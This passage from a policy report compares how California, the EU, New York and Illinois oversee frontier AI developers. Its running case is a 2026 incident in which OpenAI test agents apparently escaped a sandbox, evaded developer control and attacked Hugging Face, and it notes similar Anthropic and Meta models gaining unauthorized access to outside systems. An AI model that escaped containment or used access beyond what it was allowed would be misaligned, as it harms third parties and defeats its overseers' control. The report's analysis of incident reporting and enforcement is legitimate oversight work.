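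The exception for tests probably doesn't apply either. It covers only tests designed to bring out deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, and the company had not planned for an attack on a real company. KQED, however, took the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The hardest condition to meet is the higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with limited losses far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. Under SB 53 the developer decides first, and it could honestly reach either conclusion.

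State officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR and Redwood published their findings. Those findings would have been a good reason to revisit the question. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

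If the incident had qualified, California's law would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery to report it. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, so the report would have been due by August 5 at the latest. New York's law allows 72 hours. The starting date is open to argument because OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. In its technical report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If a company doesn't recognize an event as a critical safety incident, the reporting period may never begin.

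Nothing suggests that the incident put anyone in imminent physical danger, so the 24-hour deadline would not have applied. Agents interfering with a hospital's systems would pose that danger, but unless the model also deceived its developer, the deadline might not apply until after the first injury, because the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone.

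A report to Cal OES would have needed only the four items the law requires. Arnold and Llerena list what a reader would want to know next, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar behavior before. California's form includes none of these questions. Cal OES must review each developer's report, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs, question staff or order a test to stop. It could forward the report to someone with more expertise or authority. With four short answers and no right to ask for more, Cal OES would almost certainly fail the practical test.

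Cal OES might also have learned about the risk from OpenAI's regular summary of risks from internal use. But a developer only has to summarize the assessments it has made, and the law sets no minimum for what those assessments must cover. Arnold and Llerena point out that such a rule can reward a company for assessing less.

Private evaluators METR and Redwood carried out the closest thing to an independent investigation, but OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reports that the company limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, both of which an incident board with legal powers could have asked about.

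Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is less certain than he suggests, because that bill also covered only incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that too. The better argument for the vetoed bill is that its yearly audits would already have begun. An auditor might have questioned the sandbox before the incident, though in the first year auditors would have had no state rules on what to check.

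In the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, in which their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require reports of those either. Three disclosures in one summer, two of them after the first had made headlines, suggest that more incidents had gone undisclosed.

### The first year of enforcement

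Cal OES's first yearly summary, due in 2027, may show how many reports it has received. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the most specific accusation of a violation, which came from a nonprofit called the Midas Project. In May OpenAI published the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to assign it one of three tiers for each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

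OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under an older internal plan, its Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. That answer is weak on loss of control because the older plan does not assess that risk, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires it to publish a summary of the results of assessments under its framework. If a court found three violations, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million.

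The law's disclosure rules allowed the Midas Project to make this case by comparing two sets of public documents, without inside access. This method cannot show whether an assessment was any good, and it works only when a framework contains definite promises. If OpenAI had written that it would "consider loss of control where appropriate", there would have been little to check, so the law may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

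Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has been the most active of the three. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). His office opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed the company around the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). SB 53 doesn't provide for subpoenas, so the office presumably relied on its general powers.

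Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he blamed the hack on a lack of safeguards. These accusations don't depend on showing that OpenAI should have filed an incident report, so the lawsuit could succeed without settling what counts as a reportable incident.

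A subpoena can compel disclosure of logs, emails and earlier warnings that Cal OES has no power to demand. But it usually comes after something has gone wrong, and the people reading the records need enough technical skill to understand them. The technologists Bonta planned to hire could be California's most useful technical staff for this work.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Its leaders had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

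### Sorting incidents and judging frameworks

Ziosi and colleagues expect California's early decisions to shape the system for years, including decisions about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how the state should triage information about incidents. They warn that some questions about implementing such laws will inevitably stay unresolved. They conclude that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

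The OpenAI case shows why triage is hard. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox may have exploited a careless setup error that the company can fix quickly, or it may have defeated good defenses and then concealed what it did. The second is far more worrying, but a short plain statement could describe both in nearly the same words. To tell them apart, Cal OES would need either a longer form or the right to get answers from the developer. A long form for every incident might discourage reporting, so Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first, with details later or when officials ask.

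A detailed framework helps outside readers catch a broken promise, but it can also tie a company to tests that soon become useless. SB 53 partly solves this problem by letting a large developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't assign any office to judge whether the original promises were adequate or the reasons for changing them were good.

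The Carnegie study describes the "trust but verify" approach as empowering government bodies to check industry's claims. SB 53 only partly achieves this aim. The Attorney General can sue a company over a false statement, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but no California office has a routine right to see a company's tests or repeat them.

The study's author list also shows how few people do this work and how quickly they change jobs. Michael Chen, who worked on the study at Oxford, is now at Cal OES, which gives the state at least one specialist in the field. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the working group behind the 2025 California report, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, has joined OpenAI. Two other authors, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, are at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Nothing suggests that any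 of them did anything improper, but some of the people who know best what California's law was supposed to achieve now work for companies it covers. To keep such people, a state will have to offer them more interesting work than monitoring a portal. On November 18, two days after Bonta's lawsuit, the governor announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

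## The European AI Office and its scientific panel, 2024 to 2026

The closest working example of an agency paired with appointed experts on frontier models is the AI Office in Brussels, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the Commission set it up by a decision of January 24, 2024, some months before the AI Act came into force. A scientific panel of 60 experts can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model. The panel can't give developers orders, but the Commission can, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse.

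The scientific panel is easy to confuse with two other bodies with similar names, the AI Board and the Advisory Forum. The AI Board represents the governments of the member states. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 members discussed AI incidents and the automation of AI research, but also national business such as AI literacy. The Advisory Forum collects views from industry, civil society and academia. The Commission appoints members of the scientific panel for their expertise, not to represent anyone.

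### Choosing the 60 experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission to advertise places on the panel in an open call and choose people with up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise on AI or its effects. It gives no seats to interest groups, whereas California's 2024 bill would have given them some. The regulation allows at most 60 experts, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) advertised all 60 places in June 2025. Filling them took almost a year. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on June 1, 2026, two months before the power to fine developers took effect.

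Nationality rules limit the choice of members considerably. If enough qualified people apply, each EU country gets between one and three members, as do Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. These countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel, which leaves 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including Americans and Britons. The European Commission lists 11 members from outside these countries, so the limit may well have excluded some good candidates.

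The panel still looks well suited to the work. Its members' fields include testing what models can do, cyberattacks, developers' own security, and measuring the computing power used in training. Most members work in universities. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, who also advises Britain's AISI. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. While serving, they may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban doesn't apply to past jobs. Miles Brundage, one of two American members, used to work at OpenAI. It also doesn't clearly cover contracts held by a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, a private evaluator that has tested OpenAI's models. The regulation deals with such links mainly by requiring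 members to declare their interests and those of close relatives. The panel's secretariat must publish these declarations.

The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation doesn't let it remove members at will, a power the 2024 California bill would have given the governor. The Commission could still decline to reappoint a member it found troublesome.

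Panel members can claim travel costs, but they earn fees only for tasks that the AI Office requests and the Commission assigns to them. Their support staff come from the Office and from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The panel therefore relies partly on the agency it is supposed to warn, unlike the American reactor committee, which has its own staff.

### How a qualified alert works

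A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning about a particular model. Under the AI Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's most heavily regulated class, models "with systemic risk". After an alert, the Commission can put a model in that class even if its training used less computing power than the threshold. This partly addresses Newsom's objection to the California bill, that a law based on size misses small but dangerous models.

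An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members decide to prepare it. They don't have to wait for the AI Office to ask.
2. If they need the developer's documents, a rapporteur, the member leading the task, asks the Office to obtain them. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request, and the rapporteur has to show that the work can't go ahead without the documents. The Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses.
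3. A majority of all members, at least 31, approves the alert.
4. The panel sends it through a secure channel. It must give a contact point at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, along with anything else the panel considers relevant.
5. Within two weeks the AI Office decides whether to use its powers over the developer or close the alert. It must inform the AI Board before it acts.
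6. If the Office does act, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

Members are paid only for work the Office requests, so they have no financial incentive to start an alert themselves. They may also struggle to get evidence, because only a rapporteur can request documents and, under the regulation, the Commission and the secretariat choose the rapporteur.

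Confidentiality restrictions allow only the rapporteur and two contributors to read what a developer hands over, so the other 57 members would have to vote largely on what those three tell them. The panel's rules can also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. That would make it easier to reach 31 votes among people with other jobs, but an alert that many members had not actively supported would probably carry less weight.

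Two weeks is short for a government office, but the period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. The regulation doesn't require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert. If the Office had to publish its reasons, with secrets removed, it would be harder for it to ignore the panel quietly.

### What the Commission can demand

Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision in the meantime as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers. The Commission now has four main powers under the Act, which it exercises through the AI Office:

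| Power | What it allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand safety documents and any further information needed to check compliance | At any stage of checking a developer |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, with access through the developer's interface or other means, including source code | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Require measures | Make the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
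| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access or ignoring a required measure |

The maximum EU fine for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales would be $600 million, while California can seek $1 million per violation. According to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

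A recall is the most drastic measure. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility in September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's escaped agents. Regnier said developers should "get their house in order". A recall could work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off access, but it would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

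### Staff, money and outside testers

The plan in May 2024 was for the European AI Office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. A year after its June 2024 launch, the Office had just over 100 staff, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. It didn't pass 140 until about two years after the plan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports the figures that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU could enforce its rules. More than 40 of the staff worked in the AI safety unit, and most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

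Other counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the evaluation unit, while McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These figures may overlap, and some people may have moved from other jobs in the Commission. In any case, the safety team is much smaller than AISI's technical staff of more than 100, and it has to enforce a law as well as understand the models.

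Two of the Office's most important technical posts stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no head until December 2025, a year and a half after the Office was launched (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse has worked in digital policy for two decades. The Office also lacked a lead scientific adviser, who was meant to focus particularly on testing and evaluating models (Euronews, 2025). The Commission filled that post only around the time enforcement began, appointing Alessandro Abate, who researches verification, which means checking that automated systems behave as they should (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

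The Commission still listed Abate as a panel member in November 2026. If he holds both positions, he could vote on whether to send an alert to the office he advises. One vote in 60 will rarely matter, but the Commission could avoid the problem by replacing him with someone from the panel's reserve list.

Limited funding is part of the recruitment problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* cites the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, which puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million (about $55 million). AISI began with £100 million, more than twice as much. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025.

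Critics have asked for a much larger team. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks later asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. It also predicts that the present team will act mainly on complaints because it can't check every company systematically. That seems likely, since about 18 models are above the European computing threshold and the Office has roughly two safety staff per model to cover everything from pathogens to hacking.

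The Office will therefore need outside testers. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. If it chooses a panel member, it has to consider whether the evaluation would compromise that person's other panel work.

The Office has begun to work out whom it can trust to run such tests. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and its *Call for participants* seeks experts' advice on embedded evaluations. Contractors will probably depend less on developers' goodwill here, because the Commission can require a developer to provide access for a test. The Commission would still need enough of its own specialists to write the contracts and notice a bad result.

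### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties. Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the providers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

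That question was topical after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained unauthorized access to three other organizations. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about the incidents and then helped write the requests to both companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe all instances in which their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The requests covered more than the limited review that METR and Redwood had carried out on OpenAI's terms.

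The panel has done little else, since it is only six months old. Its members first met in person on November 23 and discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of that meeting doesn't mention a qualified alert. An alert about the escaped agents would have added little by then, because the Office was already investigating. The alert procedure will matter more when the panel sees a danger that the Office has missed or would prefer not to act on.

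By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission officially said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would have little effect on development risks if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure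 of risk assessment during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the law covers such research.

Virkkunen is more confident and considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have strong powers over released models but much weaker ones during internal testing.

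### Political pressure

The people who decide how to respond to an alert work for the Commission, which is a political body. McNeil notes that recent European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, and the leading developers are mostly American. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax" and that Washington resists international regulation. The Commission also faces criticism in Europe for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few people.

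The Commission says it will keep enforcing its rules. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic partly support his claim, but asking questions is politically much easier than fining a large American company or withdrawing its model. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether the Commission had given in to political pressure, because it could do so simply by taking longer to assess the replies.

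The panel offers limited protection against this. It can put a warning on record that the Office must answer, and members can't lose their seats merely because of how they vote. But the Commission decides whose terms to renew, and it appoints one of the members as chair after the panel makes a recommendation.

### Finding a mistake in a safety report

The AI Office has a good chance of catching an error that is visible in a developer's documents. It receives detailed Model Reports from developers that sign its code of practice, and it can demand more when the documents don't support their conclusion. It rejected the papers that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, which suggests that someone read them closely enough to see what was missing.

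An error that leaves the documents consistent is harder to find. The Office could check for a faulty test setup, for example, by asking for the logs and settings. If these didn't settle the matter, it could obtain access to the model and have someone repeat the trials. Cal OES can't do either of these things. But the Office's staff would first have to suspect the fault, and a team this size can't look closely at every test. By December, the Commission had not gone beyond written questions in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so its ability to run a demanding test of its own is still unproven.

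Without the Commission, the panel would fail the test, because it has no legal right to a developer's records and no computers or budget for testing. It adds a wider range of expertise than 40 officials are likely to have, and the right to raise problems that the Office didn't ask about.

Another government could easily copy the open call, the published declarations and the two-week deadline, but the legal powers behind them would be harder to reproduce. Developers answer the Commission's questions because a false answer can lead to a fine and the Commission can keep their models out of a market of 27 countries. If a US state set up a similar panel alongside an office like Cal OES, an alert from the panel could at most lead the office to pass the warning on.

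## New York's oversight office and Illinois's audit law, 2025 to 2026

New York and Illinois both supervise frontier AI without an expert board. New York gave the work to a new office inside its financial regulator, which can write rules and bill developers for its costs. Illinois left most of the checking to private auditors that developers hire. Both states copied their definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident from California's SB 53, so the three laws apply to much the same companies and events.

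### From the December signing to the March amendment

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

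The amendment removed some of the state's best means of checking a developer's work. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the December version required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to make unredacted safety documents available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency division. The final text contains neither duty. The maximum fines were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and are $1 million and $3 million in the final text.

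New York kept a permanent office. The December version had sent documents to an emergency agency, as California does, but Hochul wanted the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reports that state officials presented this as building on the department's existing strengths. One of those strengths is probably cybersecurity, since the department already enforces its own security regulation for financial companies. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the department's authority now extends to AI developers outside finance.

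On January 13, 2026, Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the same department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). DIGIT now runs the RAISE Act, but Hochul intended it to have a much broader role. It would coordinate the state's work on online safety and technology, where recent laws cover social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*. With so many subjects to cover, the office could easily spend most of its time on social media complaints, which will far outnumber reports about frontier models.

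### What developers must send to DIGIT

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the office three kinds of document. The first is a registration, which the Act calls a disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. It lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, and the company must renew it at least every two years. DIGIT must publish the names of the companies that file, so New York will have an official list of large developers, which California lacks. The main contact person is responsible for receiving the office's questions, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the company to answer them.

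Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. In New York, the 72 hours start when a developer decides that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. A company that has the facts but is slow to conclude that an incident has happened can therefore miss the deadline. In OpenAI's escaped-agents case, DIGIT could have asked whether the irregular activity in May was enough to establish a reasonable belief.

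But the shorter deadline applies to the same four kinds of incident as California's, so OpenAI could have disputed just as easily that the break-in was reportable. The report would also have been just as short, since the Act requires the same four items.

Every three months, large developers send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer can use a different schedule only if DIGIT agrees, whereas in California the developer chooses. DIGIT may also forward these summaries to other government bodies, which Cal OES has no express permission to do.

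The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and this limit could weaken the office's oversight. A company that trained a model in Texas and let only its San Francisco staff use it would probably have no duty to tell DIGIT about the model until releasing it. A developer with researchers in New York City would find it harder to use this exception. The incidents of summer 2026 all involved testing inside companies, so much of the danger could fall outside the office's reach.

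### Rules, reports and fines

DIGIT's most useful power is to write regulations. The Act lets it adopt rules to carry out the law and consider requiring more information if that would help safety and transparency, such as what happened after an incident, or the transmission of safety frameworks to the office. DIGIT could therefore write a longer incident form with questions about sandboxes and earlier warnings, which California's form omits and Cal OES has no power to add.

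The limits of this power are less clear. DIGIT can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, which is in the statute. It might try to require reports of near misses as "additional reporting", but a developer might well challenge that in court as a duty the Legislature never approved. A rule giving the office access to models or test logs would be even more vulnerable to challenge, because every example in the Act concerns sending or publishing information.

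From 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report that gives anonymized information about incidents and recommends any changes to the law. It can accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for New York's, but developers that follow the federal rule must send DIGIT a copy of each report when they file it, which California's law does not require.

DIGIT can fine a company only $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information. A year of fines comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the Attorney General can seek the larger fines, which apply when a company hides an incident, makes a misleading statement about risk or breaks its own safety framework.

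### Charging developers

The department must charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the full cost of running the law, but the Act doesn't say what the shares should be proportional to. If DIGIT sets them in proportion to revenue, Google will pay many times as much as a company just above the $500 million threshold. An equal split would favor the biggest companies. If a developer doesn't pay, DIGIT can levy the amount owed, but the $1,000 daily fine doesn't apply.

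Either way, the amounts are small. If five developers registered and equally split the cost of ten specialists at AISI's maximum salary, each would pay about $390,000 a year. Even if computers, managers and office space tripled that cost, the smallest developer's share would be under 0.3% of its revenue.

This arrangement is better than the fees in California's 2024 bill, which the state would have collected mainly when a company filed a certification. New York can charge companies for the cost of the office whether or not they release a model that year. Companies could still dispute the amount, and a governor who wanted a weak office could keep it small, since the Act sets no minimum staff.

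### DIGIT's first months

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on September 21, 2026, nine months after she first signed the Act. Marc Gilman became deputy director and will oversee the Act's rollout (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school.

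DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when enforcement begins.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Developers send their incident reports to DIGIT, and the Act requires DIGIT to consider forwarding them to the Attorney General but lets it decide whether to do so. The unit will therefore depend heavily on what DIGIT forwards. James can also receive information through the whistleblower portal that her office publicized to technology workers in September. The portal may be important because the RAISE Act has no section protecting employees who report a danger.

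The office also faces federal opposition. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on AI announced a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with his light-touch policy. Hochul called his approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", while a White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would harm American innovation. If a court suspended the RAISE Act, DIGIT would probably lose the reports and income it receives from developers.

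### The research center at Binghamton

A university may supply the technical staff that DIGIT lacks. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). In January, SUNY had described the center mainly as a place for foundational research, but its remit now includes independent tests of frontier systems, according to *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton* (Daws, 2026). The center will also work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks, according to a Taiwanese news article, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

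The center has better resources than most state bodies. Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026) reports $55 million in funding, including $30 million in donations led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg LP. Spread over five years, that would be $11 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget but slightly more than the federal testing center was due to receive in 2026. More than 80 researchers will take part, according to Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium of New York research universities whose $40 million supercomputer came fully online in August, according to the governor's office in *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026).

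Eighty researchers spread across the state would probably do less testing than 80 full-time testers, because many presumably have students, grants and other projects. The interim co-director, Jeannette Wing, is also Columbia University's executive vice president for research, according to Newsroom America. Academics are also used to publishing their findings, which could conflict with the secrecy some tests need.

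The bigger problem is that the RAISE Act gives neither DIGIT nor the center a right to test a model before release, switch off its safeguards or read a developer's logs. The researchers can test a released model as any paying customer can, but they need the company's agreement for anything further. DIGIT could perhaps show them incident reports, since SUNY is a state body, but it must restrict the internal-use reports to people authorized to see them. Clearing researchers at private universities would be harder.

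Even so, the partnership could catch some mistakes. If a company reported that its released model refused all requests for help with a pathogen, the center could test this claim with far more prompts than the company had used. A failure to refuse would be good evidence that the published result was misleading. But the center could not repeat tests run with the model's safeguards off, which usually determine how dangerous the company considers the model.

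### A financial supervisor for AI

Bank supervision has several features that would suit frontier AI. Bank examiners visit a company regularly, read its internal records and tell it privately what to fix, without waiting for a disaster or a lawsuit. Confidentiality helps because a bank that admits a weakness in public may start a run on its deposits, and an AI company that does so may help attackers. Financial regulators also commonly charge the companies they supervise, so New York's department has the staff and procedures for billing.

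States already have ways to share confidential information with one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to pass confidential AI safety reports between states. This would be useful because one incident may soon produce separate reports in New York, Illinois and California, and an office in one state might notice something the others missed.

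The weakness in this argument is that New York put DIGIT in the department without giving it the department's most important tool. Examiners are effective because they can inspect a bank's books, but nothing in the RAISE Act lets DIGIT do the same at an AI company. DIGIT receives summaries and reports written by the company. The Act moved an emergency agency's paperwork to a financial regulator and added industry funding and the power to write rules.

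The other objection is that the department knows banks, not AI models. Some of its knowledge carries over. A specialist in bank cybersecurity could probably judge from a report whether a company responded adequately to stolen credentials or a badly isolated test network, and several of the worst AI incidents of 2026 were partly failures of this kind. But a bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, while no comparable number exists for how hard a tester tried to get dangerous answers out of a model.

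Gilman's appointment fits the same pattern. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that has to open a portal, write forms and draft regulations within a few months. He would notice if a company's framework promised a test that its report never mentioned. His next hires will determine whether the office can also judge the tests that companies do carry out. If they are mostly lawyers too, DIGIT will be good at noticing when documents are missing but will often miss errors in the ones it receives.

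### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois's Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires the yearly audit that New York dropped. It passed nearly unanimously in May 2026, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

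The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise resembles New York's law, with the same 72-hour deadline, the same maximum fines and a similar charge on developers. The main differences are these:

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Office in charge | DIGIT | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident reports go to | DIGIT | The agency and the Attorney General |
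| Yearly independent audit | None | From 2028 |
| General power to write rules | Yes | None in the Act |
| First yearly public report or report to legislators | 2028 | 2029 |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | None | Yes |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting, with copies to DIGIT | The whole Act, if the federal standard also requires audits |

Illinois's whistleblower protection is broader than California's in one respect. Most of its provisions, like SB 53's, cover only employees who work on the risk of safety incidents, but the Act also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the Act in good faith. The provision in the last row of the table could matter more, because if Congress passed a similar law, a developer could follow the federal rules and have no further reports to make to Illinois.

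Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditing firm must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It doesn't have to use those people on the audit, so a large accounting firm with a few AI contractors might qualify.

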